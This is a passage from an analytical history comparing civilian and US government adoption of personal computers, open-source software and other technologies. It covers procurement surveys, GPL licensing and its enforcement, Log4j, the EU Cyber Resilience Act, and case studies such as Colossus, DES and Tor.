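The 1983 figure of 210,000 is the least reliable. GSA took *Time* magazine's estimate that the country had 3.5 million personal computers and multiplied it by 6 per cent, the government's traditional share of the nation's computing resources. The Office of Technology Assessment thought the result was probably too high, because the government owned an unusually large share of big computers and might not own the same share of small ones. Steady growth between the survey's figures for 1980 and 1985 would give only about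 22,000 machines in 1983. GSA's own survey of purchases found 7,908 in fiscal year 1983, and GSA staff believed the true number was at least three to five times higher, or roughly 24,000 to 40,000. The 210,000 estimate was therefore probably several times too high.

The survey figures have problems too. They include word processors and some computer terminals, as long as each cost less than $10,000. The survey also relied on agencies to say what they had owned five years earlier, although GAO's *Small Computers in the Federal Government* (1983) had found that some did not know how many small computers they then owned. If agencies overlooked half of their 1980 machines, the number doubled about every 13 or 14 months instead of every 11, which is still very fast.

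At least one entry in the 1987 count is odd. It lists 138 machines at the Education Department, all bought that year. Either a cabinet department had no personal computers until then, or nobody had recorded the earlier ones.

### How small computers avoided central review

Congress had put federal computer buying under central control in 1965, when computers were large and expensive, because it worried that IBM dominated the market and that agencies managed their machines badly. Those controls had little effect on a computer that cost a few thousand dollars. The National Bureau of Standards' *Microcomputers*, published in June 1983, reports that officials thought the government was not ready to control machines costing less than $10,000, the lower limit for GSA's rules on computer systems. In fiscal year 1984 agencies paid about $3,700 on average for a small computer, so an office could buy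 two and stay under that limit.

The bureau's staff interviewed managers at about a dozen organisations between August 1982 and January 1983. They chose ones already exploring personal computers, so their findings probably make the government look more enthusiastic than it was. The first buyers in these agencies were often scientists and technical staff, many of whom had used a computer at home or read about one. They wanted to work without waiting for a central computer department or losing time when its mainframe broke down. Some brought their own machines to the office.

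At the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, many scientists had bought computers without the help or knowledge of the computing staff. The agency had to survey its employees to find out what they were using. Elsewhere, people who understood the machines became unofficial advisers, and some got so many questions that they had no time for their jobs.

Managers who saw the early users at work then began ordering computers for other staff. Spreadsheets were a large part of the attraction, because they let an official compare several versions of a budget without a programmer's help. By 1985 about 90 per cent of the units in the congressional survey were using spreadsheets.

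To make buying easier, GSA hired a small business, Math Box, in June 1983 to run computer shops for federal agencies. The first opened in Washington that August. Sales rose from about $12.8 million in the first year to $31 million in the second. GAO's *ADP Equipment* (1985) compared the shops' prices with those GSA had already negotiated with other suppliers. In May and June 1985, agencies paid an estimated 12.8 per cent more at the shops for the same products, and 22 per cent more for software. The comparison left out shipping costs and the value of the shops' free services, but none of the ten buyers the auditors interviewed had used those services much.

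Convenience probably explains most of the extra spending. An agency could spend up to $100,000 on one order at a shop without advertising it, but had to give 15 days' public notice before placing an order of more than $50,000 under the negotiated contracts. Buying from the shop also meant dealing with one supplier instead of perhaps four for a typical system of computer, memory board, modem and printer. GAO found 13 cases in 14 months in which agencies might have split a large order to stay under the shops' limit.

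### The auditors' warning

In a 1983 letter to the president's budget director, GAO wrote that the use of small computers had "advanced much faster than agencies' efforts to manage these resources". Its auditors had found one agency about to spend $7 million on minicomputers, which were larger than personal computers, while the twenty or so small machines it already owned were running at about 15 per cent of capacity. Another agency had written the same program six times in different offices. The auditors also worried that untrained staff were writing programs whose results nobody checked, and that agencies would not be able to connect so many incompatible machines.

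These examples came from preliminary work, so they can't show how common the waste was. Some managers who spoke to the standards bureau thought it sensible to delay setting policy because the technology was changing so quickly. Others worried that strict control would discourage people from experimenting. But in its letter, GAO asked mainly for guidance on buying, security and shared standards, which agencies could have adopted without stopping anyone from experimenting.

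Agencies gave security little attention. Several told the National Bureau of Standards that locking up the computer and its floppy disks was enough, and the general view was that manufacturers would add protection when customers needed it. In the 1985 survey, about 75 per cent of responding agencies had no explicit security policy for microcomputers. An agency without a written policy might still have been careful, but the survey also found weaknesses in security for larger systems, with about 40 per cent of agencies having gone five years without assessing the risks to systems that held sensitive information.

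General rules came in December 1985, when the White House budget office told agencies to plan their computer purchases and protect information according to its sensitivity. The Office of Technology Assessment thought most of these rules repeated earlier policy, with too little detail to help much in practice. By 1987, when Congress passed the Computer Security Act, the government had hundreds of thousands of small computers. The act required agencies to write security plans for systems with sensitive information and to train the people who used them.

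### A rule about television interference

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had acted much earlier on a different problem, radio interference. In the 1970s millions of Americans bought citizens' band (CB) radios to talk to each other over short distances, and the signals spoiled their neighbours' television reception. Smith cites a 1977 news report that CB radios caused 83 per cent of the complaints the FCC received about television interference. Computers also gave off radio noise, and complaints about them were increasing.

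In September 1979 the FCC adopted limits on radio interference from computers, warning that without quick action the country might face another "intolerable interference problem". The limit for home machines was about three times as strict as the one for office equipment, because the commission was mainly concerned about interference with neighbors' television reception.

Manufacturers had to pay for tests and often added heavy metal shields. The magazine *Kilobaud* complained that the FCC would treat a computer with 8K of memory as a different machine if its owner could upgrade it to 16K. These costs were hardest on small companies. Smith argues, plausibly, that the limits eventually made computers better by forcing engineers to design circuits that emitted less radio interference. He also argues that the industry would probably not have developed Wi-Fi without the limits, but he offers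 little evidence for this.

Like the regulators of car exhaust, the FCC knew how the harm occurred and could measure it, so it could act early on a new product without predicting what people would do with it. It also revised the rules as the industry changed. It brought its approval requirements for personal computers closer to those of other countries (FCC, 1996), and by 2015 it had handed all certification testing to private bodies, according to In Compliance Magazine's *A Selective History of Part 15 of the FCC Rules*.

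### The leads for personal computers

Counting from the Altair gives these results for the US government.

| Measure | Civilian date | State date | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Altair, 1975 | no known independent invention | undefined |
| Use | hobbyists, 1975 | 1980 at the latest | +5 years at most |
| Scale | hobbyists, 1975 | between 1985 and 1987 | +10 to +12 years |
| Rule | hobbyists, 1975 | limits adopted in 1979, first deadline in 1981 | +4 to +6 years |

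The use lead is an upper limit. Agencies reported 2,307 machines in 1980, and probably not all of them were word processors, so the first federal office to use a personal computer may well have done so a year or two earlier. The lead would even reverse, to about −2 years, if the Micral N counted as a personal computer. The French company R2E delivered this small computer in 1973 to a state agricultural research institute, which wanted it for field measurements. Like the Altair, it was built around a microprocessor, but the institute wanted it to run equipment, not for one person to own and control, so the positive figure describes the personal computer better.

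Nearly all the units surveyed had spreadsheets by 1985, so by that measure routine use had arrived. But there was only one machine for every forty people, so most staff still worked without a computer, and 1987 may be a better date. Much of the scale lead came from the years when personal computers were of little use in an office. Counting from VisiCalc in 1979 instead of the Altair shortens the lead to six to eight years.

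The rule lead depends on how we treat older rules on radio noise. *In Compliance Magazine* says that general FCC requirements already covered computers before 1979, although manufacturers were not designing their machines to meet any limit. According to Smith, the FCC first applied these requirements to computers in its 1979 decision. But in October 1979 *Television Digest* reported a "relaxation" for home computers and video games, so stricter limits probably already applied to some machines that plugged into a television. Apple sold the Apple II without the part needed to connect it to a television, which another company sold separately. If those limits applied when the Apple II went on sale in 1977, the lead was only two years.

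Sources also give different deadlines for the 1979 limits, probably because the dates applied to different classes of machine. *Kilobaud* told makers of small computers to comply by January 1981, while *In Compliance Magazine* gives October 1981 for new equipment and October 1983 for older equipment. None of these rules limited what people could do with a computer, so users were free of computer-specific rules for longer than manufacturers were.

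### Whether the hobbyists' norms survived

Hobbyists in the mid-1970s expected to share programs freely, and Bill Gates objected. He and Paul Allen had written a version of the programming language BASIC for the Altair. In 1975 someone took a paper tape of it from a MITS demonstration, and a Homebrew member made dozens of copies and gave them away at a club meeting. In an open letter to hobbyists in February 1976, Gates complained that "most of you steal your software". He said that fewer than a tenth of Altair owners had bought BASIC and that the royalties came to less than $2 per hour of work. He argued that nobody could afford to write good software for nothing.

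Some hobbyists replied that Gates had written BASIC on a Harvard computer that the government had paid for. Others wrote simpler versions of the language and published the code for anyone to use. But companies adopted Gates's view, and Congress made clear in 1980 that copyright protects computer programs.

Federal agencies mostly accepted that they should pay for software. The managers interviewed for *Microcomputers* told their staff to use only legal copies, and some set up rooms where people could try a program before their office bought it. The managers were unsure whether opening a package meant accepting the licence inside.

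Agencies also used some of the hobbyists' free software. The US Geological Survey adapted Modem 7, a program enthusiasts had written to let small computers exchange files by telephone, and gave its version to other agencies. The Agriculture Department's systems gave farmers access to free programs from state colleges. The standards bureau set up an electronic bulletin board, another hobbyist invention, where people inside and outside government could exchange messages and software. Free sharing therefore survived as a minority practice, and free software licences later gave it a firmer legal basis.

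The hobbyists' preference for open hardware did better. Other companies copied the Altair's system of connectors, which became known as the S-100 bus, so that their circuit boards would fit it. Around 1982 the Air Force's advisers on small computers recommended the bus to their users as an industry standard. The IBM PC soon made it obsolete, but IBM published enough of the PC's design for other companies to make boards and, before long, entire compatible computers. One of the typical government systems that GAO priced in 1985 combined a Compaq computer, a Hayes modem and an Epson printer. Buyers can still assemble a desktop computer from several companies' parts, although many laptops and nearly all phones are much harder to modify.

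In federal offices, users lost most of their control over their computers. The Labor Department was already discouraging single-user computers in 1982 because it did not want an important system to depend on one employee. In 2007 the White House budget office ordered agencies to adopt standard Windows security settings that normally prevented ordinary staff from changing the system. At home, the owner of a personal computer can still install almost any program. Apple never gave iPhone owners the same freedom, and it began to allow other companies' app stores in the European Union in 2024 only because a new law required it.

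The owner's control also came with a security problem. Designers of early personal computers assumed that one trusted person would use each machine, so the operating system on the IBM PC let any program change any file. Customers wanted to keep running their old programs, and Microsoft did not move most home users to a version of Windows with proper separation between users and programs until 2001. Hobbyists and companies had about ten years to make security a norm for small computers before governments used them routinely, but they had little reason to do so while most machines were not connected to a network.

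## Open-source software: licences that governments came to accept

The hobbyists who shared copies of BASIC in 1975 had no legal right to do so. In the 1980s Richard Stallman, a former programmer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, created a legal basis for sharing software. He used copyright, the same law that software companies used to prevent sharing. Government staff relied on software shared on this basis for years before official policy clearly allowed it.

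In *Initial Announcement*, Stallman (1983) promised to write GNU, a complete operating system compatible with Unix, and give it away. He started in January 1984. People began using the GNU text editor, Emacs, in 1985, and he published the first version of his licence, the GNU General Public License (GPL), in February 1989. GNU still lacked a finished kernel, the core program that controls a computer's hardware. Linus Torvalds, a student in Helsinki, released a kernel called Linux in 1991. At first he banned anyone from selling it, but he adopted the GPL in 1992, and people combined Linux with GNU programs to make a complete free system.

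### How a copyleft licence works

The simplest way to share a program is to give up the copyright and put it in the public domain. But a company can then change the program and sell it without the source code, so its customers lose the freedom the author meant them to have. The Free Software Foundation's *GNU General Public License, version 1* (1989) prevents this through copyleft, in which the author keeps the copyright and attaches conditions to it.

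1. A programmer writes a program and owns the copyright. Nobody else may copy, change or distribute it without permission.
2. The programmer attaches the licence, which gives everyone that permission. They don't have to ask or pay.
3. The permission has conditions. Anyone who distributes a changed version must mark the changes and put the whole work under the same licence. They must also supply the source code, or offer it in writing for at least three years.
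4. Everyone who receives a copy gets a licence directly from the original programmer. The distributor can't add restrictions.
5. Anyone who distributes the program on other terms loses the licence automatically. If they carry on, they infringe the copyright and the programmer can sue. People who received copies from them keep their own rights as long as they follow the conditions.

A company that adds a payroll feature to a GPL accounting program may sell the result at any price, but its first customer can get the source code and give copies to anyone. If the company uses the new version only in its own offices, it does not have to share the code.

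Permissive licences, such as the BSD, MIT and Apache licences, also count as open source but require much less, usually just that distributors keep the copyright notice and the licence text. Companies can therefore build the code into closed products, as Microsoft did when it included zlib, a free library for compressing data, in Office.

| Licence | May a company sell a modified version without the source code? | May it run a modified version as an online service without sharing the changes? |
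|---|---|---|
| Permissive (BSD, MIT, Apache) | yes | yes |
| GPL | no | yes |
| Affero GPL (AGPL) | no | no |

The GPL's conditions apply when someone distributes a program, so a company that only runs it on its own servers doesn't have to meet them. The AGPL, a stricter licence for server software, covers this case.

The GNU Project's *What is Copyleft?* argues that copyleft also helps programmers whose employers would rather sell their improvements. It says employers usually release the improved version as free software once they learn that distributing it any other way would be illegal. The GNU Project promotes copyleft and gives no figures for this claim, but an employer in that position does have little to gain from leaving the work unreleased.

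For years it was unclear whether an American court would enforce such conditions. The answer came from a dispute over software for controlling model trains. Robert Jacobsen managed a group that wrote such software and published it under the Artistic License, another open-source licence. Matthew Katzer, who sold competing software, copied some of the files into his product. According to Stanford CIS (2008), he did not describe his changes or include the licence information, though the licence required both. A district court in California thought Jacobsen could claim at most a breach of contract. That claim would have been worth little, because contract damages usually depend on how much money was lost, and Jacobsen was giving his software away.

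In August 2008 the Federal Circuit appeals court disagreed. The licence allowed copying "provided that" the user met its terms, and as the law blog Filewrapper explains, California law treats those words as setting a condition. Anyone who copies without meeting the condition infringes the copyright, so the owner can ask a court to stop them. The GPL uses the same words. The appeals court sent *Jacobsen v. Katzer* back to the lower court, and the two men settled in 2010. German programmers already had this protection, because a Munich court had enforced the GPL in 2004.

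### Early users in government and business

The US Defense Department required the GPL in a contract in the 1990s, when it paid New York University to write a free compiler for the programming language Ada. A compiler turns source code into something a computer can run. The project, GNAT, began in 1992, according to NYU's *The GNAT Project*. Robert Dewar, one of its leaders, recalled in a message to an online discussion group that the contract included the full text of the GPL and made the university assign the copyright to the Free Software Foundation (Dewar 1997, *what DOES the GPL really say?*). The assignment mattered because a copyright owner can always release the next version on different terms.

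Some companies that sold Ada compilers fiercely opposed the project. Partly as a result, the department said it wanted the compiler only for academic research and left out features that commercial users needed. Dewar and a colleague added those features during sabbaticals, without government pay. By 1997 the Air Force Academy was teaching with GNAT. Dewar had by then founded a company to support the compiler, which gave him a reason to praise it, but he had also worked under the contract he was describing.

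NASA was an early user of Linux. In 1994, engineers at its Goddard Space Flight Center built the first Beowulf cluster, a group of ordinary personal computers that ran Linux and worked together on scientific calculations. Fischer (2014) tells the story from the management's side in *The Roots of Beowulf*. According to the Computer History Museum's *Beowulf-Class PC Clusters*, cheap hardware had only just become good enough for such a cluster.

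Large companies joined in at the end of the decade. In December 2000 IBM announced that it would spend $1 billion on Linux the following year. Microsoft's chief executive, Steve Ballmer, called Linux "a cancer" in 2001 because the GPL's conditions spread to any program that incorporated the code, but Microsoft contributed code to the Linux kernel in 2009. In 2014 a new chief executive, Satya Nadella, said the company loved Linux, and in 2018 it bought GitHub, the main website where programmers share open-source code, for $7.5 billion.

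The NSA published its own version of Linux, Security-Enhanced Linux (SELinux), in the same month as IBM's announcement, less than a year after the government stopped requiring licences to publish encryption code. In ordinary Linux, an attacker who took over a program with administrator rights could control the whole machine. SELinux labels each running program and file, and a central policy lists which programs may use which files. An attacker who takes over a mail server can reach only the files that the policy lets a mail server use.

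NSA researchers built the security system in Security-Enhanced Linux for two experimental operating systems before adding it to Linux. Loscocco (2000) told Linux developers in *Security-enhanced Linux available at NSA site* that the agency chose Linux because of its growing success and because outsiders could review the work. He released the code under the GPL as a prototype for discussion. Developers added it to the main Linux kernel in 2003, and most Android phones now use it.

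### The MITRE survey

Some agencies were writing open-source software while staff at others believed they couldn't use it. Lisa Wolfisch Nyman of the Census Bureau recalled that many public employees at a 1999 conference said their employers had forbidden its use, according to eWeek's *Open Source on Rise in Government*.

The best early evidence of actual use comes from MITRE's *Use of Free and Open-Source Software (FOSS)* (2003). MITRE, a non-profit research organisation that works mainly for the government, surveyed the Defense Department by email for two weeks in 2002. It found 115 open-source applications and 251 examples of their use. The GPL covered 52 per cent of the applications, and the next most common licence covered 6 per cent. Most people used the software without looking at the source code. They usually chose it for its features and reliability, and groups that wanted only to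 save money were more likely to be disappointed.

The survey was better at finding kinds of software than at measuring how much people used them. Towards the end, new replies mostly named applications already on MITRE's list, which suggests that the list was nearly complete, although a few of its 115 applications were not strictly open source. But only nine examples mentioned GCC, the GNU compiler that dominated C programming, and MITRE thought the true number was hundreds or thousands of times higher. MITRE did not draw a random sample, so its figures can't show what share of defence systems used open-source software.

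MITRE then considered what would happen if the department banned open-source software. Many web services would shut down, at least temporarily, and some programming projects would stop. Security teams would suffer more than MITRE had expected. Of the examples, 44 came from organisations involved in security, which used open-source tools to look for weaknesses in their networks and could repair the code themselves during an attack. MITRE also found that a similar restriction already existed in the licence for one Microsoft toolkit, which prohibited using the toolkit with GPL software, although Microsoft was selling another product that contained GPL tools.

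Most of the department neither approved nor disapproved of open-source software, a position MITRE called "limbo". Some programmers therefore hid it from their superiors, fearing someone would call it unapproved. Official records of approved software from those years would probably have missed much of what people were using.

### Permission in writing

In May 2003, the Pentagon's chief information officer issued guidance meant to make clear that the department could use open-source software and develop its own (Wheeler, *New DoD memo on Open Source Software*, 2009), but confusion continued. The Navy separately approved open-source software in 2007 (Route Fifty, *DOD open-source memo could change software landscape*, 2009).

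On 16 October 2009 the department tried again with *Clarifying Guidance Regarding Open Source Software (OSS)*. In it, Wennergren (2009) noted that many open-source programs were already running on both classified and unclassified systems. He wrote that open-source software nearly always counts as commercial software, which federal law requires agencies to prefer over custom work. An older security rule restricted free programs that came without a warranty, because nobody could repair them. Wennergren explained that the rule did not ban open-source software, since the government has the code and can repair it. He also corrected the belief that the department would have to publish any changes it made, even on secret systems. Many licences require publication only if users pass the changed program to someone outside their organisation.

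The memorandum made no new policy, since everything in it was already legal. The department had spent more than six years clearing up a misunderstanding of its own rules.

In August 2016 White House policy moved from using open-source software to publishing it. In *Federal Source Code Policy*, Scott and Rung (2016) noted that the government was spending more than $6 billion a year on software and that agencies risked paying twice for much the same code. They told agencies to share new custom code with each other and, in a three-year trial, to release at least 20 per cent of it to the public. National security systems were exempt. An agency could measure the 20 per cent by lines of code, cost or number of modules, so an agency with ten new modules could meet the target by publishing the two smallest.

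The policy had no means of enforcement. More than eight years later, 13 agencies still shared no list of their code, according to Federal News Network's *Agencies required to share custom software under new law*. In December 2024, Congress required agencies to share code with each other, but they may use private repositories, so the public need not see it (Morrison Foerster 2025). Some agencies go further by choice. The General Services Administration, for example, committed in January 2026 to an "open-first" approach in its own software (GSA 2026). The order to publish code had limited effect, although the use of open-source software had spread through US agencies without any order.

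### European governments change suppliers

Several European governments have gone further and replaced commercial office software. The German state of Schleswig-Holstein decided in 2024 to move about 30,000 computers from Microsoft Office to LibreOffice, a free alternative. By the end of 2025 it had switched nearly 80 per cent of the computers outside its tax offices. In January 2026 the French government said that by 2027 civil servants would replace Microsoft Teams and Zoom with Visio, a video service the state had built from open-source software.

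Governments use open-source software partly to avoid licence fees, but officials have become more concerned about depending on American suppliers. In 2025, after the US government imposed sanctions on the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, news agencies reported that he had lost access to his Microsoft email account. Microsoft denied that it had stopped serving the court. Later that year the court decided to switch to a German open-source package.

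Earlier moves did not always last. Munich moved about 15,000 computers to Linux by 2013, then voted in 2017 to return to Windows. Staff had complained about trouble exchanging files with other offices, the kind of incompatibility that had disappointed some of MITRE's respondents. The newer projects have more political support, but it's too early to tell whether they will avoid the same problem.

### Log4j and the cost of maintenance

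Under the GPL, software comes "as is" and the user must pay for any repairs. Permissive licences have similar terms. Nobody can reasonably expect volunteers to guarantee software they give away, but as governments came to depend on these programs, they also came to depend on people who had no obligation to help them.

Log4j is a free library that records what a Java program is doing. It belongs to the Apache Software Foundation, and a small group of mostly unpaid volunteers maintained it. Since 2013 it had included a feature that looked for special instructions in the text it recorded. If the text contained a certain kind of web address, Log4j contacted that address and could download and run code from it. An attacker therefore only had to type such an address into a login form or chat window and wait for the program to record it.

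An engineer at the Chinese company Alibaba reported the Log4j flaw to Apache on 24 November 2021, and it became public about two weeks later. On 17 December the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, gave federal agencies six days to fix or disconnect affected systems. Many agencies did not know which systems were affected, because Log4j had arrived inside other companies' products. Wennergren had told managers in 2009 to ensure that any program had support before approving it, but they could hardly do that for a component they didn't know they had. One cabinet department spent 33,000 hours on the response. A federal review board later predicted that vulnerable copies would remain in use for a decade or more.

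Wennergren had also listed public review of the code as an advantage of open-source software. The dangerous feature in Log4j had been public for eight years, and anyone could have found the flaw, but few people had been paid to look for it.

In January 2022 the White House invited large technology companies and open-source foundations to discuss who should maintain such software. Later that year Germany set up a fund to pay for maintenance, and Log4j became one of the projects it supported. The Chinese government, by contrast, suspended a partnership with Alibaba's cloud business for six months because the company had not promptly told the authorities about the Log4j flaw.

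### The Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union went beyond funding and placed legal duties on the companies that profit from the code. Its Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in October 2024, covers most software and connected devices sold in the EU. A manufacturer must assess the security risks of its product and fix flaws for as long as people can expect to use it, usually at least five years. It must also check third-party components, including open-source ones. Since 11 September 2026 manufacturers have had to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw. Most of the other duties begin on 11 December 2027. The largest fines will be €15 million or 2.5 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

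Open-source foundations feared that the European Commission's first draft of the Cyber Resilience Act, in 2022, could impose the same duties on volunteers as on companies. Legislators responded by exempting people who publish code without a commercial purpose. They also created a category, the open-source steward, for organisations such as foundations that support software meant for commercial use. A steward must have a written security policy, cooperate with regulators and report some serious problems, but it can't be fined.

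Unlike permissive licences, the act also requires a manufacturer that finds a flaw in an open-source component to tell the component's maintainers and to share any fix it has written.

### The leads for open-source software

People shared source code long before GNU, but Emacs in 1985 is a reasonable starting point for software whose author meant it to stay free.

| Measure | Civilian date | State date | Lead |
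|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | GPL, 1989 | no known independent invention | undefined |
| Use | Emacs, 1985 | NASA's Linux cluster, 1994 at the latest | +9 years at most |
| Scale | Emacs, 1985 | between 2002 and 2009 | +17 to +24 years |
| Rule | Emacs, 1985 | first court rulings, 2004 in Germany and 2008 in the US | +19 to +23 years |

Civilians' actual lead in using open-source software is probably much shorter than nine years, because government laboratories were on the same networks as the universities that shared GNU programs, and a scientist could download one without leaving a purchase record. For Linux alone, the lead is three years at most.

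The two dates for use at scale come from MITRE's findings and Wennergren's memorandum. Both concern the Defense Department, so the range is less certain for civil agencies. Routine use may also have begun before anyone noticed. Much of the internet's email passed through a free program called Sendmail, so agencies that relied on email in the mid-1990s probably relied on open-source software too. That would cut the lead at scale to about eleven years. Counting from Linux instead of Emacs to the two Defense Department dates gives a lead of 11 to 18 years.

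On the strictest reading, the rule lead is zero, because American copyright law already covered computer programs in 1980. But that law let programmers choose their own terms, and courts did not apply it to open-source licences until much later. In the 1990s, export rules on encryption covered some free programs, but only because those programs contained encryption. Laws on the security of open-source software took far longer. The EU adopted the Cyber Resilience Act 39 years after GNU Emacs was released.

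### Which norms survived

The right to read, change and share open-source code has survived almost intact. Companies and governments that once distrusted the licences now publish software under them, and courts enforce them. Stallman could make his norm enforceable without a new law because the licences relied on copyright, which governments already had reason to protect.

Volunteers have lost much of their control over Linux to companies, which now employ the people who write most of the changes. Governments also have some influence over who takes part. In October 2024 the project removed about a dozen Russian developers from its list of maintainers because of sanctions. Those developers can still copy and change Linux, but they no longer have an official role in deciding what goes into it.

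Volunteers often remain in charge of smaller projects because nobody else wants the work. One man maintained xz, a compression tool used in most Linux systems, in his spare time. Someone using the name Jia Tan spent about two years helping him, gained his trust and the right to publish new versions, and in early 2024 added a hidden way to break into computers running xz. A Microsoft engineer found it that March, before it had spread widely, after noticing that logins took half a second longer than usual.

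Reciprocity, the expectation that people who benefit from shared code will share their improvements, has weakened most. Cloud companies can rent out access to a GPL program without distributing it, so they don't have to share their changes. Permissive licences don't require sharing even when the software is distributed. The AGPL closes part of this gap, but it does not make a cloud company publish the separate software it uses to run the service. MongoDB, a database company, used the AGPL until 2018, when it decided this was not enough and wrote a stricter licence. The Open Source Initiative, which approves open-source licences, has not approved it.

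Elastic, which makes search software, dropped its permissive licence in 2021 after a long dispute with Amazon. Amazon took the last version under the old licence and continued it as a separate project, OpenSearch. When the database company Redis tightened its terms in 2024, Amazon, Google and others continued its earlier code as a separate project too. Elastic and Redis have since added the AGPL as an option, but the rival versions continue, because neither company could withdraw the permission it had already given.

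## What made the leads long or short

Open-source software has a long civilian lead on every applicable measure, based on the main estimates. The order of the other three technologies depends on the measure. The table shows each main estimate in years, with the range from other reasonable dates in brackets.

| Technology | Invention lead | Use lead | Scale lead | Rule lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
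| Public-key cryptography | −6 to −1.6 (−6 to +0.2) | +7 at most (−4 to +7) | +8 to +25 | 0 (0 to at least +20) |
| Packet networks | +4 at most (or undefined) | about 0 | about +27 (+13 to +27) | about +5 (+5 to +21) |
| Personal computers | undefined | +5 at most (−2 to +5) | +10 to +12 (+6 to +12) | +4 to +6 (+2 to +6) |
| Open-source software | undefined | +9 at most (+3 to +9) | +17 to +24 (+11 to +24) | +19 to +23 (0 to +23) |

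The scale lead for cryptography is the roughest figure. The lower end applies if the US government's public-key telephones count as routine use by 1988. The upper end reflects later adoption by civil servants in ordinary departments, who began to get identity cards with public-key credentials only after a presidential directive in 2004.

Packet networks rank last on use but first on scale. Cryptography ranks second on use, but last if PGP counts as the first civilian use instead of AT&T's link encryptors. Using the alternative dates instead of the main ones almost reverses the order on rules, giving cryptography and the research internet leads of about twenty years and open-source software no lead.

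Personal computers have the shortest scale lead by most measures, and they also spread fastest inside government. They went from the first known machines in federal offices to routine use in five to seven years, compared with eight to fifteen years for open-source software and about 26 for packet networks.

### Technologies that the state or a large company led

Outsiders did well with all four technologies in the table, so it can't show what stops a civilian lead from forming. Britain's wartime codebreakers, IBM, the French telephone service and a US Navy laboratory each got ahead of outsiders in some part of computing, and their cases help to show what can stop one.

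By late 1941, codebreakers at Bletchley Park in England knew how to read messages from the Lorenz machine, which the German army used for high-level traffic, but their method was too slow to be practical. In March 1943 Tommy Flowers, a Post Office engineer, started work on an electronic machine to speed it up. His managers doubted that so many vacuum tubes could run reliably. *Cryptology's Role in the Early Development of Computer Capabilities* (Boone and Hearn, 2015) reports that his machine, Colossus, worked on the first attempt in January 1944 and cut the time to process a message from weeks to hours. Ten were running by the end of the war. The British destroyed eight soon afterwards and the other two in the 1960s, and kept the project secret until the 1970s.

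The American computer ENIAC, which the US Army paid for, went into operation at the University of Pennsylvania in 1946. Even if it counts as civilian, civilians were about two years behind the state. Some of the codebreakers' knowledge reached industry because people changed jobs. In 1946 former Navy codebreakers founded Engineering Research Associates, which built computing equipment under a Navy contract, and one of them, William Norris, later started the computer company Control Data. Boone and Hearn wrote for the NSA's history centre and may give codebreaking too much credit for an industry that also grew out of ENIAC.

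Differential cryptanalysis, a way of attacking ciphers, stayed secret for about sixteen years. The Data Encryption Standard (DES) scrambles a message in 16 rounds, mixing it with the key and looking up the result in tables. An attacker who follows one message soon gets lost, because he doesn't know the key. With this method he follows the difference between two messages instead. Let a and b be the same part of each message, k the key, and ⊕ an operation that marks where two strings of bits differ. Then:

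(a ⊕ k) ⊕ (b ⊕ k) = a ⊕ b

The difference between two inputs to a table doesn't depend on the key. Each table turns six bits into four, and 32 pairs of inputs have any given difference. If the results were evenly spread, each of the 16 output differences would come up twice. In one DES table, though, the input difference 110100 produces the output difference 0010 for eight of the 32 pairs. The attacker links likely differences from round to round, has a huge number of message pairs encrypted, and looks for pairs whose encrypted versions differ as he predicted. He can work out parts of the key from those pairs.

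Coppersmith (1994), in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks*, revealed that he and the rest of IBM's design team had known the method by 1974 and built DES to resist it. They let no output difference occur for more than eight pairs in 32, so each table on the attacker's path cuts the chance of success to a quarter or less of what it was. They also arranged the connections so that a path passes through an average of at least 1.6 tables per round, or about 19 over twelve rounds. If the tables act independently, the probability that a pair follows the path is at most 1 in 4¹⁹, or about 1 in 275 billion.

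After discussions with the NSA, IBM kept its reasons for the design of DES secret, because publishing them would have revealed differential cryptanalysis. Sean Murphy published the method in 1990, and Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, who had been working on it since 1988, soon published more. Coppersmith wanted to dispel suspicions of a hidden weakness in his own design, but outside evidence supports his account. In *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard* (1993), Biham and Shamir found that almost any change to the structure of DES made it much weaker, and that breaking the full cipher took about 140 trillion chosen messages.

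Outsiders were therefore 16 years behind, measured from 1974 to 1990. IBM was a dominant company, so this was not strictly a state lead, and Coppersmith does not say whether the NSA had found the method independently. Because the attack was secret, other designers spent those years making ciphers without knowing about it. Biham and Shamir used it against FEAL, a Japanese cipher, and Snefru, a function for checking data that Ralph Merkle had designed.

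France's state telephone administration launched Minitel, an online service, in the early 1980s. It gave households free terminals, at first to replace the printed directory. Private companies ran thousands of services on the network, from train bookings to chat, and the administration collected their fees through the telephone bill. Millions of French people were therefore online years before most Americans, on a network whose rules the state had set from the start. In 1997 the prime minister, Lionel Jospin, warned that Minitel could hold back newer technology, and the service closed in 2012.

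Tor, a network that hides who is communicating with whom, began as a project at the US Naval Research Laboratory in 1995. It wraps a message in several layers of encryption and sends it through a chain of volunteers' computers. Each computer removes one layer and learns only which computer sent it the message and where to send it next. If only the Navy had used the network, anyone who saw a connection would have known it came from the Navy, so the developers opened it to the public in 2002 and released the code for anyone to use. Although the state led in developing Tor, the laboratory was building on an idea that the cryptographer David Chaum had published in 1981.

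### Testing six possible causes

Secrecy delays outsiders more reliably than it delays the state. Because GCHQ kept its invention of public-key cryptography secret, no one outside the intelligence agencies could use it. Secrecy probably slowed GCHQ as well, but Flowers also worked in secret, and he had Colossus running within a year.

High capital costs favour whoever can pay, which fits the state's lead with Colossus, Minitel and the ARPANET. Cost also fits the civilian lead in personal computers, because a hobbyist could afford one. It does not explain public-key cryptography, where the state was first even though Clifford Cocks needed only one evening and no equipment. It also does not explain the time to routine use, because the federal government bought many expensive mainframes early but took decades to use packet networks everywhere.

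Open-source software took longer than personal computers to gain general acceptance in government, even though anyone could copy it free of charge and someone had to buy the computers. Scientists and programmers brought it into federal agencies without waiting for permission. Open-source software fits the idea that easy copying lengthens the rule lead by leaving officials with nobody to regulate, but encryption programs were just as easy to copy and export rules already covered them.

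Small-purchase rules best explain why government adopted personal computers quickly, since the machines were cheap enough to escape central review. Open-source software was free and so fell under any spending limit, but doubts about whether they were allowed to use it held government users back.

Urgent need explains Colossus well, because the codebreakers were fighting a war and their existing method was too slow. It doesn't explain Paul Baran's network, which the US Air Force needed but never built. Urgent need may lead to a working system only when an organisation is able and willing to build it.

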